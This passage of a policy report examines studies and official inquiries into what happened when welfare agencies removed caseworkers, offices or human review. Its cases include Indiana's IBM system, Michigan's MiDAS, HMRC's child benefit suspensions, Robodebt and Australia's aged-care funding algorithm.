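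The placebo tests, which look for effects on programmes that IBM did not run, where there should be none, are slightly less reassuring. Enrolment in Social Security pensions and in Medicare, the health insurance for older people, hardly changed. Enrolment in free school meals fell by 2–3%, which could be chance, but enrolment in Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment to poor people who are disabled or old, fell by a similar amount, and that decline was statistically significant. Wu and Meyer suggest that caseworkers used to tell clients about these other programmes. That is plausible, but need among poor households in the two groups may also have begun to diverge for some other reason. A divergence of 2–3% could not explain the losses in food assistance or cash welfare, though it could explain much of the loss in Medicaid.

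### Fewer people on all three programmes

One year after the switch, enrolment was lower than it would otherwise have been by 15% in SNAP, 24% in TANF and 4% in Medicaid. The table also shows the system's average effect over three years on the monthly rates at which people joined and left.

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Enrolment after one year | Rate of joining | Rate of leaving | Enrolment six years after the switch |
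|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 6–12 months | −15% | −6% | +12% | −3%, not significant |
| TANF | 6 months | −24% | −16% | +10% | no difference |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4% | −7% | +1%, not significant | −2% |

In September 2007, the counties that later switched had about 251,000 people on SNAP, 36,000 on TANF and 352,000 on Medicaid. At those levels, the one-year percentage losses come to roughly 38,000 people on SNAP, 9,000 on TANF and 14,000 on Medicaid. Medicaid therefore lost more people than TANF, even though its percentage loss was the smallest of the three and TANF's was the largest. The groups overlap, because 88% of TANF recipients were on all three programmes.

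Before the change, about 11% of TANF recipients left the programme each month, so the 10% rise in that rate meant about one more departure a month for every hundred recipients. Among cases that included an adult, who had to meet work requirements and prove earnings, the increase was nearly two. Children whose case included no adult had little income to verify, and their rate of leaving did not rise.

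TANF lost many more people than Medicaid. The difference must come mainly from the programmes, not from TANF recipients being poorer and coping less well with the new system. Wu and Meyer tested this by following people who had been on all three programmes just before the switch. Over three years, TANF enrolment in this group fell by 10%, SNAP by 4.5% and Medicaid by about 0.5%, which is indistinguishable from zero. TANF recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income. Medicaid recipients usually had to renew only once a year, and hospitals and doctors had a reason to help them. Each extra form was another document IBM could lose. Indiana could probably have avoided many of the losses by asking for renewals less often, even with the same call centres.

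The decline in food assistance was about 8 percentage points larger in counties with above-median poverty, and the decline in cash welfare was 14 points larger. Counties that switched in 2008 did better than those that switched in October 2007. They may have learned from the early troubles, but they also spent less time under the system before the state ended it.

The recovery after 2009 was uneven. TANF enrolment eventually caught up, but this does not show that the affected families recovered the benefits they had lost. Indiana limits adults to 24 months on the programme, so most people who lost it in 2008 would have left within a few years anyway, and new families replaced them.

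A gap of about 2% in Medicaid enrollment remained four years after IBM's system ended. If the gap is real, a system that lasted about two years kept some people without health coverage for much longer, perhaps because they had stopped trying to enroll. But this is the least secure finding. IBM's system arrived in whole groups of counties at once, so the 59 counties are not 59 separate tests. When Wu and Meyer allow for this by treating the state as six regions, the three-year declines in food assistance and cash welfare remain statistically significant, though only at the lenient 10% level, and the decline in Medicaid does not.

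### Which people dropped out

Economists have two opposing theories about whom paperwork keeps from getting benefits. One is that it deters people with little need, who value their time more than the payment, leaving more for the needy. The other is that it stops those who most need help, because they are ill, poorly educated or overwhelmed. Indiana's records support both theories, at different stages.

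Wu and Meyer linked benefit records to tax records to see how much people had earned before the switch. People who joined SNAP under IBM's system had prior incomes about 9% lower than new recipients would have had without it, and were more likely to have a disabled person in the household. The people it kept out at this stage were therefore relatively well off. The opposite happened at renewal, where people who left SNAP had incomes about 8% lower than leavers would have had without the system, had received the benefit for about 9% longer, and were more likely to have a disabled person in the household.

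Wu and Meyer suggest that hassle discourages both kinds of people, but at different stages. Someone with a fairly good income might apply once, find the process tiresome and give up, while someone who depends on the benefit for years has to get through repeated renewals. The results for TANF and Medicaid mostly point in the same direction but are less precise.

The overall average does not show this. The people who remained on SNAP were, on average, about 3% poorer than recipients had been before, and slightly needier on most other measures. An official who looked only at that average could report that the new system was directing help to the neediest people, even though it was cutting off some of the neediest recipients.

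### Lower enrolment is not the same as wrongful denial

The studies of Indiana's records measure how many people received benefits, not how many were entitled to them. A 15% fall in food assistance could therefore include people who were wrongly denied, people who qualified but hung up after an hour on hold and never received a decision, and people who did not qualify but whom a friendly or careless caseworker would have approved. The part of the fall due to that last group would be a legitimate saving for taxpayers.

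In federal audits of food assistance, the share of cases with excessive payments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. Reducing fraud and error was one of the state's aims, and the state may have partly achieved it. However, the audits cover the whole state, including the counties that kept their caseworkers, and they leave out everyone the system had refused or cut off.

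The people who dropped out at renewal were poorer than those who usually leave, which makes it much harder to believe that most of them did not qualify. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) provides stronger evidence from another setting, the interviews that SNAP recipients must have when they renew. Recipients given a later interview date had less time to reschedule if they missed it. The later dates reduced successful renewals by 22%, although the date should have made no difference if everyone who failed to renew was ineligible. Most of those who lost the benefit were soon back on it, but a quarter stayed off for over a year, and the people who failed because of the date were as needy as the average recipient.

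Wu and Meyer conclude that wrongful exclusions rose greatly, and mostly among needier people. This goes a little further than their evidence allows, because they observe income, not eligibility, and a poor household can still fail to qualify. But the known faults, such as documents that nobody opened, had nothing to do with whether a person qualified, so they are unlikely to have removed only ineligible people.

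The study also cannot isolate the effect of losing the caseworkers, because a private contractor took over at the same time, clients had to send their documents again, and the technology failed. It gives one figure for the combined effect. If IBM had answered the phones and opened the post, enrolment might have fallen much less, or hardly at all. The state also kept the final decision, so the figures do not estimate what happens when an agency removes human review, which is a different task from human support.

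### Social Security offices that closed

Office closings avoid part of this problem, because an agency can close an office without changing how it decides cases. The US Social Security Administration has about 1,230 field offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits, check their work history or income, and often collect medical records. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) examined 118 closings of these offices. State examiners in other offices make the medical decisions, and those same offices continued to make them after a field office closed.

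Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost an office with areas whose own office closed several years later. This is a good choice because the agency might close offices where demand is already falling, so areas that never lost an office could differ in ways that matter. Areas that lost theirs later are more likely to be similar, provided that the agency did not time the closings by local demand. Deshpande and Li present evidence that the timing was effectively random.

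After a closing, applications from the surrounding area fell by 10%, and the number of people who eventually received disability benefits fell by 16%. The decline lasted at least two years. It was largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

The second figure matters more for the question of wrongful exclusion. If closings had mainly discouraged hopeless claims, recipients would have fallen by less than applications, and the people who still applied would have had a better chance of success. Their chance went down instead. The ratio of the new approval rate to the old is

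(1 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.93,

so approvals per application fell by about 7%. The raw counts make the same point more starkly. Each postal area lost about 3.3 applications and 2.6 approvals per quarter. If all the lost approvals belonged to people who never applied, nearly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with about half of applications in general.

Deshpande and Li read the result as evidence that closings discourage people who would have been approved. But some of the decline could come from people who applied with thinner files because nobody had helped them collect their medical records. An examiner who followed the rules correctly would then refuse a person who qualified. The difference matters little to the person concerned, but it matters to an agency because only the refused applicant can appeal.

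Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall in applications to longer drives, 54% to crowding at the remaining offices and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. The average wait for people who walked in rose by less than five minutes and the average processing time by 3.4 days. These increases hardly seem large enough to deter people from applying for a disability benefit, but the number of applications that took longer than 40 days rose by 70%, so a smaller group probably waited much longer than the averages suggest. Crowding also affected people who phoned, and more people contact these offices by phone than in person. Applications also fell in the areas around the neighbouring offices, which had stayed open.

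The savings were mostly rent. Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society $5.40 for every dollar of benefit, a net loss of $1.2 billion over all 118. They count applicants' time and the value of disability benefits to people who deserve them as costs, and the money saved on people who don't as a gain. The result therefore depends on who is considered deserving. The loss is large under the government's own medical standard, but the closings produce a net gain if only the most severely disabled are thought to deserve benefits.

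A fall of 10–16% followed when an agency removed nearby help, even though it did not change how it decided cases and used no contractor or new software. The programmes and applicants differ from Indiana's, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that Indiana would have lost many people even if IBM's technology had worked.

Bitler, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersection of Place and Need*, find a similar pattern for food assistance in one American state. In the two years after an enrolment office closed, participation in the neighbourhood fell by 7–9%. Participation showed signs of rising when an office opened, as one would expect if the office itself made the difference. The effects were concentrated in cities, where another office is usually nearby.

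### Closures outside the United States

The Canadian province of British Columbia cut its welfare offices from 128 to 64 between 1999 and 2014, and those in Vancouver from 21 to 7. People could apply by phone and later online, but an application could require up to thirty forms, some of which the applicant had to hand in personally. Hicks (2025), in *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-Up and Targeting*, compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that had no closure in the four years before or after that loss.

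Welfare caseloads fell by 11.5% after a closure. The people who went without welfare would have received about 7,200 Canadian dollars a year on average. Disability assistance, which the same offices handled, fell by only 1.6%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a 5% decline. One reason for the difference from the American disability programmes may be that applicants in British Columbia already have a professional involved in the claim, because a doctor must complete a thirty-page booklet about their condition.

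The result depends on the choice of comparison areas. Areas that lost their office were already following a different trend from the full set of areas that kept theirs, so the assumption of parallel trends fails for that comparison. It holds once Hicks restricts the comparison to areas with similar populations, welfare rates and shares of young adults and single parents. A welfare reform in 2002 also tightened the rules just as many offices were closing, which could have produced a false effect. But closures from 2007 onwards, well after the reform, reduced the combined caseload by about as much as the earlier ones.

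Caseloads fell by 11.7% among adults who had never received assistance and by 5% among those who had, so knowing how the system worked seems to have protected people. People with a recent mental health diagnosis were less affected than others, the opposite of what one would expect if closures mainly shut out those least able to cope. Hicks finds that the losses were spread widely, with only modest differences by age and health. The closures in British Columbia did not clearly shift help towards or away from the needy.

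Distance mattered more there than in the American study of disability claims. The combined caseload fell by 13.8% where the next office was relatively far away and by 6.2% where it was closer. This makes sense in a province with remote communities and forms that people had to deliver by hand. Where most contact is by phone, busy lines are a bigger obstacle than a longer drive.

Dahan and Tarshish found no such effect in Israel. Their paper, *The unexpected impact of geographic access on take-up of social benefits*, studied the openings and closings of social security offices between 1993 and 2021 and found no significant change in take-up of the country's five largest programmes. This was true even of benefits that people must apply for, such as disability benefits, and not only of child allowances, which families receive automatically. Israel is small, and its remaining offices may have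 been near enough or had enough staff to absorb the extra visitors. An agency that can keep its remaining offices and phone lines from becoming congested has a better chance of avoiding the losses seen in North America.

All these estimates also include the effect of any help people found elsewhere. In British Columbia, public librarians and the staff of local politicians sometimes helped people with the online application after an office had closed, and charities may have done the same. Without this help the decline would probably have been larger. After 2014 the province restored some of the help it had withdrawn when it began training staff in other government offices, such as those that issue driving licences, to assist people with their welfare applications.

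## What official inquiries found when human checks were removed

The studies of Indiana and of office closures measure what happens when people lose help. Evidence about removing human checks comes mostly from auditors, courts, ombudsmen and commissions that investigated after something had gone wrong, and they rarely had a comparison group. Michigan's search for unemployment benefit fraud and the UK's attempt to stop child benefit for people who had moved abroad come close to providing one, because in each case the agency made some decisions with a human check and others without it.

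### Computer-made fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect unemployment benefit fraud and set penalties. A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When records conflicted, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and recorded fraud if the claimant didn't answer within ten days. In many cases, no official looked at the file before the penalty took effect.

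Michigan stopped making unemployment fraud findings without human review in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
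|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Human review probably explains some of the 41-point gap, but the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random. If it referred the files that looked most suspicious, more of those findings would have held up regardless of who decided them. The table is also biased in the other direction because it covers only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. It leaves out claimants whom investigators cleared, and investigators may have prevented many wrong findings this way.

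Even so, 44% is a very poor result for cases that an investigator handled. Some investigators may simply have accepted the software's findings.

In most of the reversed findings, the claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. Software can detect an overpayment from records, but it has little basis for deciding whether someone lied or misunderstood a form. An official who phoned the claimant would have had some evidence for making that judgment.

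These figures come from the agency itself, not a court or an auditor, and its categories shifted during the review. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) listed more than 20,000 computer-only cases, already reviewed, and roughly 28,000 with some staff involvement. Three months later, the first group had almost doubled and the second had shrunk, and the agency gave no reason. Some sources cite a higher error rate of 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) reported when the state had reviewed only 22,427 of about 53,600 cases.

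Appeals corrected little of this. Claimants resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period by appealing, about 7% of the total. The others had to wait for the state to review its own work, which it finished in August 2017, almost four years after the first findings. The state then had to refund more than $20.8 million. Only trained staff have made fraud findings since August 2015, a practice the state confirmed in a federal court settlement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

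### Child benefit and the missing pay check

In 2024 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), ran a pilot to find people who had left the country but still drew child benefit, which goes to about 6.9 million families. The Home Office compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with airline data and identified those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC knew this was weak evidence, because the data include trips that people booked and then cancelled. So before HMRC contacted anyone, experienced staff looked for signs that the person still worked in the UK by searching the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which holds wages reported by employers. HMRC dropped the cases they cleared. In the remaining cases, it immediately suspended payments and asked for proof of residence.

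When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved this check from the start of the process to the end, after the suspension. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, attributes the decision to a shortage of suitable staff. The experienced compliance officers HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. In a written answer published by UK Parliament (2025), a minister said the aim was streamlining.

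HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making and that staff had made each suspension. So an official still handled every case, but without checking the record most likely to reveal a mistake.

The auditors' counts from April 2026, which rest on unaudited HMRC data, show how the two stages turned out.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
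| Cleared by the pay check before suspension | 527 | 0 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a pay check after suspension | 0 | 5,327 |
| Found eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |
| Eligible people as a share of those suspended | 39% | 59% |

The missing check accounts for only part of the rise from 39% to 59%. If HMRC had cleared the 5,327 people before suspending anyone, it would have suspended 18,467, of whom 48% were eligible, and the missing check would account for a little over half of the rise. But the check that HMRC brought back in October was a simplified version that tended to favour the claimant. It cleared 22% of cases, compared with 13% in the pilot. If the original check had again cleared 13%, or about 3,000 people, 54% of those suspended would have been eligible, and the missing check would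 account for little more than a quarter of the rise. HMRC therefore stopped payments to roughly 3,000 to 5,300 people whom it could probably have cleared from its own records.

Other changes contributed. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. This increased the risk of flagging parents for absences that ended before their child was born. People who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, probably the majority, received a 14-page form with 73 questions. Once the trouble was obvious, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. HMRC believes that these phone confirmations explain the difference from the pilot, and they may well have allowed some ineligible people to keep the benefit.

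The measured share of errors also depended on the date of the count. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reported that HMRC had confirmed about 15% of the 23,794 as eligible by the end of October 2025. This was far too low because most cases were still open. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) cites a January figure of over 70% reinstated, which was too high because people who qualify tend to answer quickly, while HMRC has to wait before closing the file of someone who does not reply. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that about 14,400 people had proved eligible and 9,300 ineligible by 27 July 2026. That makes 61% of closed cases eligible.

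Some of the 9,300 may also be entitled. HMRC ends payments to people who do not respond, so the group probably includes procedural denials. The group shrank from 9,600 in March as people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence.

Northern Ireland had by far the worst results. Many residents fly out from Belfast and come home through Dublin and across the land border, where no airline records their return. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 people there, and 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible.

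No senior official had weighed these risks when staff agreed to drop the check at a workshop in May 2025. There was no formal risk assessment, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. The cross-government board that approved the wider use of the data did not know about the change, and its rules did not require HMRC to report it.

HMRC realised in mid-October that it had to act, mainly because of the phone calls. Complaints about child benefit had not risen. HMRC still opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, before it stopped at the end of the month. It has since pointed to the low number of complaints and the small amount of compensation, which was £3,200 for 51 people by April 2026. But it compensated only people who could show financial loss or distress, so this figure, like a count of appeals, leaves out some of the people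 affected.

The scheme did find many people who should not have been receiving the benefit. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, although it had expected £128 million in the first year. HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, moved the check on people's pay back to the beginning, and gave people a month to reply before suspending their benefit. Marks reports that claimants were ineligible in almost half of the first 650 or so completed cases. This is better targeting than before, but HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by then, so most results are still to come.

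### Robodebt and income averaging

Some of Michigan's false findings arose because employers reported wages by quarter, and the state wrongly assumed that people had earned them in the weeks when they claimed benefits. Australia made a similar mistake with annual figures, on a far larger scale, in its debt-recovery scheme, Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019.

Australians on income-tested benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and those earnings determine the payment for that fortnight. The tax office has only the total each employer paid over all or part of a year. Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two records was a reason for an officer to investigate, often by asking the employer for payslips. From 2016, automated software identified the mismatches and sent notices to the recipients, who had to go online and either accept the tax office's figure or enter their earnings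 for each fortnight, sometimes from several years earlier. If they did not answer, or could not find the payslips, the software divided the tax office's figure evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt.

An example with invented benefit rules shows how this creates a debt that does not exist. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar that a person earns above $150 in that fortnight. Daniel works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing. He then loses his job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives $600 in each. He owes nothing. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, and on that income his benefit would have been

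600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $175.

The software therefore finds an overpayment of $425 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills him for $5,525.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. But people often claim unemployment benefit because their earnings have just changed, so averaging is least accurate for many of the people the scheme used it on. An officer who saw the date on Daniel's last payslip would have noticed the problem at once.

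The scheme also reversed the burden of proof by making Daniel disprove the debt, which the government would normally have to prove. He might not have been able to if he had lost his payslips, his employer had closed, or the letter had gone to an old address.

The Federal Court, which approved a class-action settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful, and it heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the Commission's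 conclusion that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did".

The unlawful method would have done harm even with officers in place. In the scheme's first year, officers working by hand also applied averages when people did not reply, and those debts were just as unlawful. Officers cannot protect people if they have to follow a bad rule, but an officer free to ask for the payslips would have closed Daniel's case whatever the software had calculated. Removing the officers also removed a limit on volume. They had handled about 20,000 mismatches a year, and the automated system started about 20,000 a week at its peak, according to evidence given to a Senate committee in 2017.

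The court's totals include debts from the manual phase and people who had in fact been overpaid, since a debt can be unlawful for lack of proof and still be roughly correct. The totals therefore do not give an error rate for decisions made without human review.

### Automatic cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework

While the Royal Commission was hearing evidence, another Australian system was cancelling payments unlawfully. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. A third penalty cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. Until April 2022 the law required cancellation if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion, so that they had to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling. The two responsible agencies never built this discretion,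 in effect a power of override, into their software, which went on cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the cancellations were unlawful and that both agencies' quality checks had missed the error. The employment department had draft legal advice about the risk in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman, quoted in InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, said the department had apparently chosen to pass the risk to job seekers.

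The error led to 985 cancellations affecting 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report published in December, states that 46% of those people were First Nations, compared with about 16% of everyone using the employment service. By 1 December the government had repaid 604 people a total of about A$873,000. The Ombudsman judged the repayment scheme unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records to correct the agency's own mistake. He also mentioned concerns about cancellations on a different legal ground and cited, without endorsing the number, a Guardian report of an analysis that found more than 300,000 people had lost payments illegally. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), the head of the employment department accepted the recommendations addressed to it.

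### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's Phoenix system, which pays federal employees, is a case of premature withdrawal like Indiana's. It handles wages rather than benefits, but a clerk who has not been paid for a month is in much the same position as Ana. Before Phoenix started in 2016, the government had cut about 1,200 pay advisers in 46 departments and replaced them with about 550 staff in a single centre in New Brunswick, expecting to save some C$70 million a year. The advisers had entered changes such as promotions and parental leave and had fixed the errors that resulted. The Auditor General of Canada reported in 2017 that more than 150,000 employees were waiting for a pay correction, and that outstanding overpayments and underpayments totalled more than C$520 million. A second audit, in 2018, found that managers had cancelled a pilot that could have revealed the problems and had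 launched the system knowing it had serious faults. The government then had to hire hundreds more pay staff. As in Indiana, the software also worked badly, so the audits cannot show how much of the damage the advisers would have prevented.

### Removals that no one investigates

Inquiries are most useful for explaining how a failure happened, because investigators can demand documents and question staff. Without the audit, and with only child benefit statistics to go on, few people outside HMRC would know that thousands of families went without a check of their pay records because of a delay in moving experienced staff.

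Inquiries also show how long errors can last. HMRC stopped after about three months, when thousands of people phoned within a few weeks. The unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework averaged about 36 a month, probably too few for anyone to notice a pattern, and continued for 27 months. Errors that affect many people can also persist. Robodebt provoked public protest within months of its automation but continued for almost three more years.

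Inquiries cannot show how often removing a check goes wrong, because governments seldom investigate a service that seems to work. Suppose five agencies remove a check and cause a scandal. The failure rate is 50% if ten agencies removed the check and 1% if 500 did, but the five inquiry reports would be identical either way. Finding a missing check in all five cases proves little, since the agencies that had no trouble may have removed theirs too.

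Some failures also go uninvestigated. HMRC's pilot used experienced staff and included the pay check, but 1,411 of the 3,656 people whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible. HMRC concluded that the pilot had exceeded its objectives, and the cross-government board recommended expanding it. The auditors examined those suspensions only in 2026, after the expanded version had caused an outcry.

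## Care algorithms that assessors could not override

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office had found the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments, reported on another automated Australian system that was still in use. This system decides how much help older people get at home. A trained assessor still interviews every applicant, but since 1 November 2025 assessors have had to accept the funding level that the software calculates, even if they think it is wrong.

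### How the software sets a level of care

The Support at Home programme pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and meals so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which includes 11 established clinical tests of mobility, memory and other areas. One algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and another rates how urgently the person needs help.

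The funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, and an error of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The urgency rating also matters because more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

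Government papers released under freedom of information law, including the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override*, describe how the funding algorithm works. It first considers what the person can do unaided, then how far someone already meets the remaining needs, and finally "compounding factors" that make a case more complicated than others like it. Suppose an applicant, Margaret, can't cook or wash alone, but her daughter does both for her. The second step will tend to lower Margaret's funding level because her needs are met. If her daughter is moving abroad next month, the assessor may think a higher level is right but cannot approve one unless the questionnaire captures the change.

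HelloCare (2025) reports that the department says this is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also calls the algorithm rules-based. That is mostly right, since the same answers always produce the same result. But an official's email from October 2025 mentions regression equations in the third step, so someone presumably estimated part of the formula from data.

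The *Hindustan Times* article criticises how the tool was built. The best method would have been to record the care that people with different needs received and whether it kept them well. No public evidence suggests that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. The article also warns that errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. This is true of errors in the same direction, which could occur if many applicants play down their difficulties in front of a stranger, but random errors in separate tests partly cancel out.

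### How assessors lost the override

In May 2025 the official guide still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare. The department reversed this just before the new Aged Care Act took effect on 1 November. According to its talking points for calls to assessment organisations on the eve of the change, a new manual would come out that day and the permitted uses of the override were "now limited". The table summarises the new position.

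| Action | Allowed from 1 November 2025? |
|---|---|
| An assessor recommends short-term help, such as end-of-life care, against the tool's result | Yes |
| An assessor recommends a nursing home against the tool's result | Yes, if she doesn't also recommend ongoing home support |
| An assessor moves someone from one ongoing home-care level to another, for example from 3 to 4 | No |
| An assessor changes the result because it does not suit a First Nations person's circumstances | No, but she can use culturally appropriate tests |
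| An official asks for the correction of an error in the assessment | Yes, within 42 days |
| The older person asks the department to reconsider | Yes, in writing within 28 days of receiving the notice |

The software still had an override function and prompted assessors for a reason when they used it. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any improper use with the assessors' employers.

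Officials justified the ban by citing section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each level. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr (2026) objected that this section does not mention overriding and that the ban appears in a user guide. The department probably had the better legal argument, because a rule that fixes who belongs at each level leaves no room for assessors to choose another. The Ombudsman also concluded that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the result. But ministers could have written the Rules differently, so the law does not explain why the government wanted an algorithm without an override.

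Removing the override also saved little labour, because the assessor still had to hold the interview, do the tests and fill in the form. Automation in New Zealand's benefit system can free officials from processing routine files, but in Australian aged care the department mainly gained control over how assessors' judgments affected funding.

### What the 2023 trial tested

The department responded to doubts about accuracy by telling assessment organisations that the algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments. Assessors completed these 22,002 assessments with an earlier version of the tool during a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department then asked Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review the data.

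Taylor Fry's report, one of the released papers, examines whether the data were complete, whether the tests measured what they should, and whether the sample might contain people with unusually high or low needs. It does not examine the model the department was building from the data. Its opinion mainly concerns a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without setting the funding directly. Taylor Fry explicitly excluded the question of whether the software would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It also said that such a system should run for a period without affecting anyone's funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

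The review also found gaps in the data. Under 3% of participants, fewer than 660 people, completed the depression test or either of the two incontinence tests, probably because most people didn't need them. Assessors also seldom used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The trial may therefore have collected limited data on people with dementia. This is consistent with critics' concern that the algorithm underestimates cognitive needs, but doesn't prove it.

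Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the algorithm "was never trialled before rollout", which emerged when senators questioned officials. The department has pointed to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. Assessors did try out the questions, and the department used their answers to develop the formula. But according to the Ombudsman, this work concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Nobody tested the final version under the new law with assessors unable to change the result.

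If the department recorded how often assessors adjusted the tool's results in the 2024–25 assessments, while its guidance allowed this, those records would give a good first estimate of how often the software and a clinician disagree. The released figures on requests for review cannot provide that estimate.

### Requests for review rose about tenfold

People made 989 requests for review of IAT decisions between November 2025 and about June 2026, or about 141 a month. Under the previous system, they made 170 in the whole of 2024–25, or about 14 a month. The department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests by early June, and Liao gives the outcomes of most of them.

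| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer affirmed the decision | 92 | 15% |
| Reviewer varied the decision or set it aside | 132 | 22% |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 | 35% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers changed 59% of decisions in the 224 requests where they either affirmed or changed the decision, but only 22% of all finalised requests. A critic can cite the first figure and the department the second. The 59% figure better shows how often reviewers who examined a decision disagreed with it, but the 65 missing requests make it uncertain. It would fall to 46% if reviewers affirmed all 65 and rise to 68% if they changed them all.

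The withdrawals are even harder to interpret. Some people may have withdrawn because an assessor corrected a wrong answer and the software then produced a higher level. Others may have been too ill or tired to continue.

Requests may have risen for reasons other than less accurate decisions. Support at Home was a new programme with new funding levels and charges, so people had more reason to check their results. Newspapers and politicians publicised the possibility of errors, and the Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people complain, had 50% more requests for information and advocacy over three months. Chatbots have also made a request easier to write. In May 2025, an assessor could adjust the result and might have settled a disagreement in person, whereas a year later the only remedy was often a written request.

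That last change is itself a decline in quality, but it also means the tenfold rise in requests does not show that the software's errors rose tenfold.

Requests were also rare relative to the number of assessments. The 170 requests came to fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At the same pace, assessors would have completed about 117,000 in the first seven months of the new programme, and 989 requests would be about eight in a thousand. The pace may have changed, and the department publishes actual volumes in its *Single Assessment System (SAS) quarterly needs assessment data report* (2026). Either way, nearly everyone did not contest the result, and as the reversal-rate formula shows, appeals reveal almost nothing about how many of those people were wrongly assessed.

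Reviewers' decisions may also understate the problem. If section 81-10 binds reviewers as it binds assessors, reviewers could have thought some of the 92 decisions they affirmed were too low.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation. Anderson published his 104-page report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other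 called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

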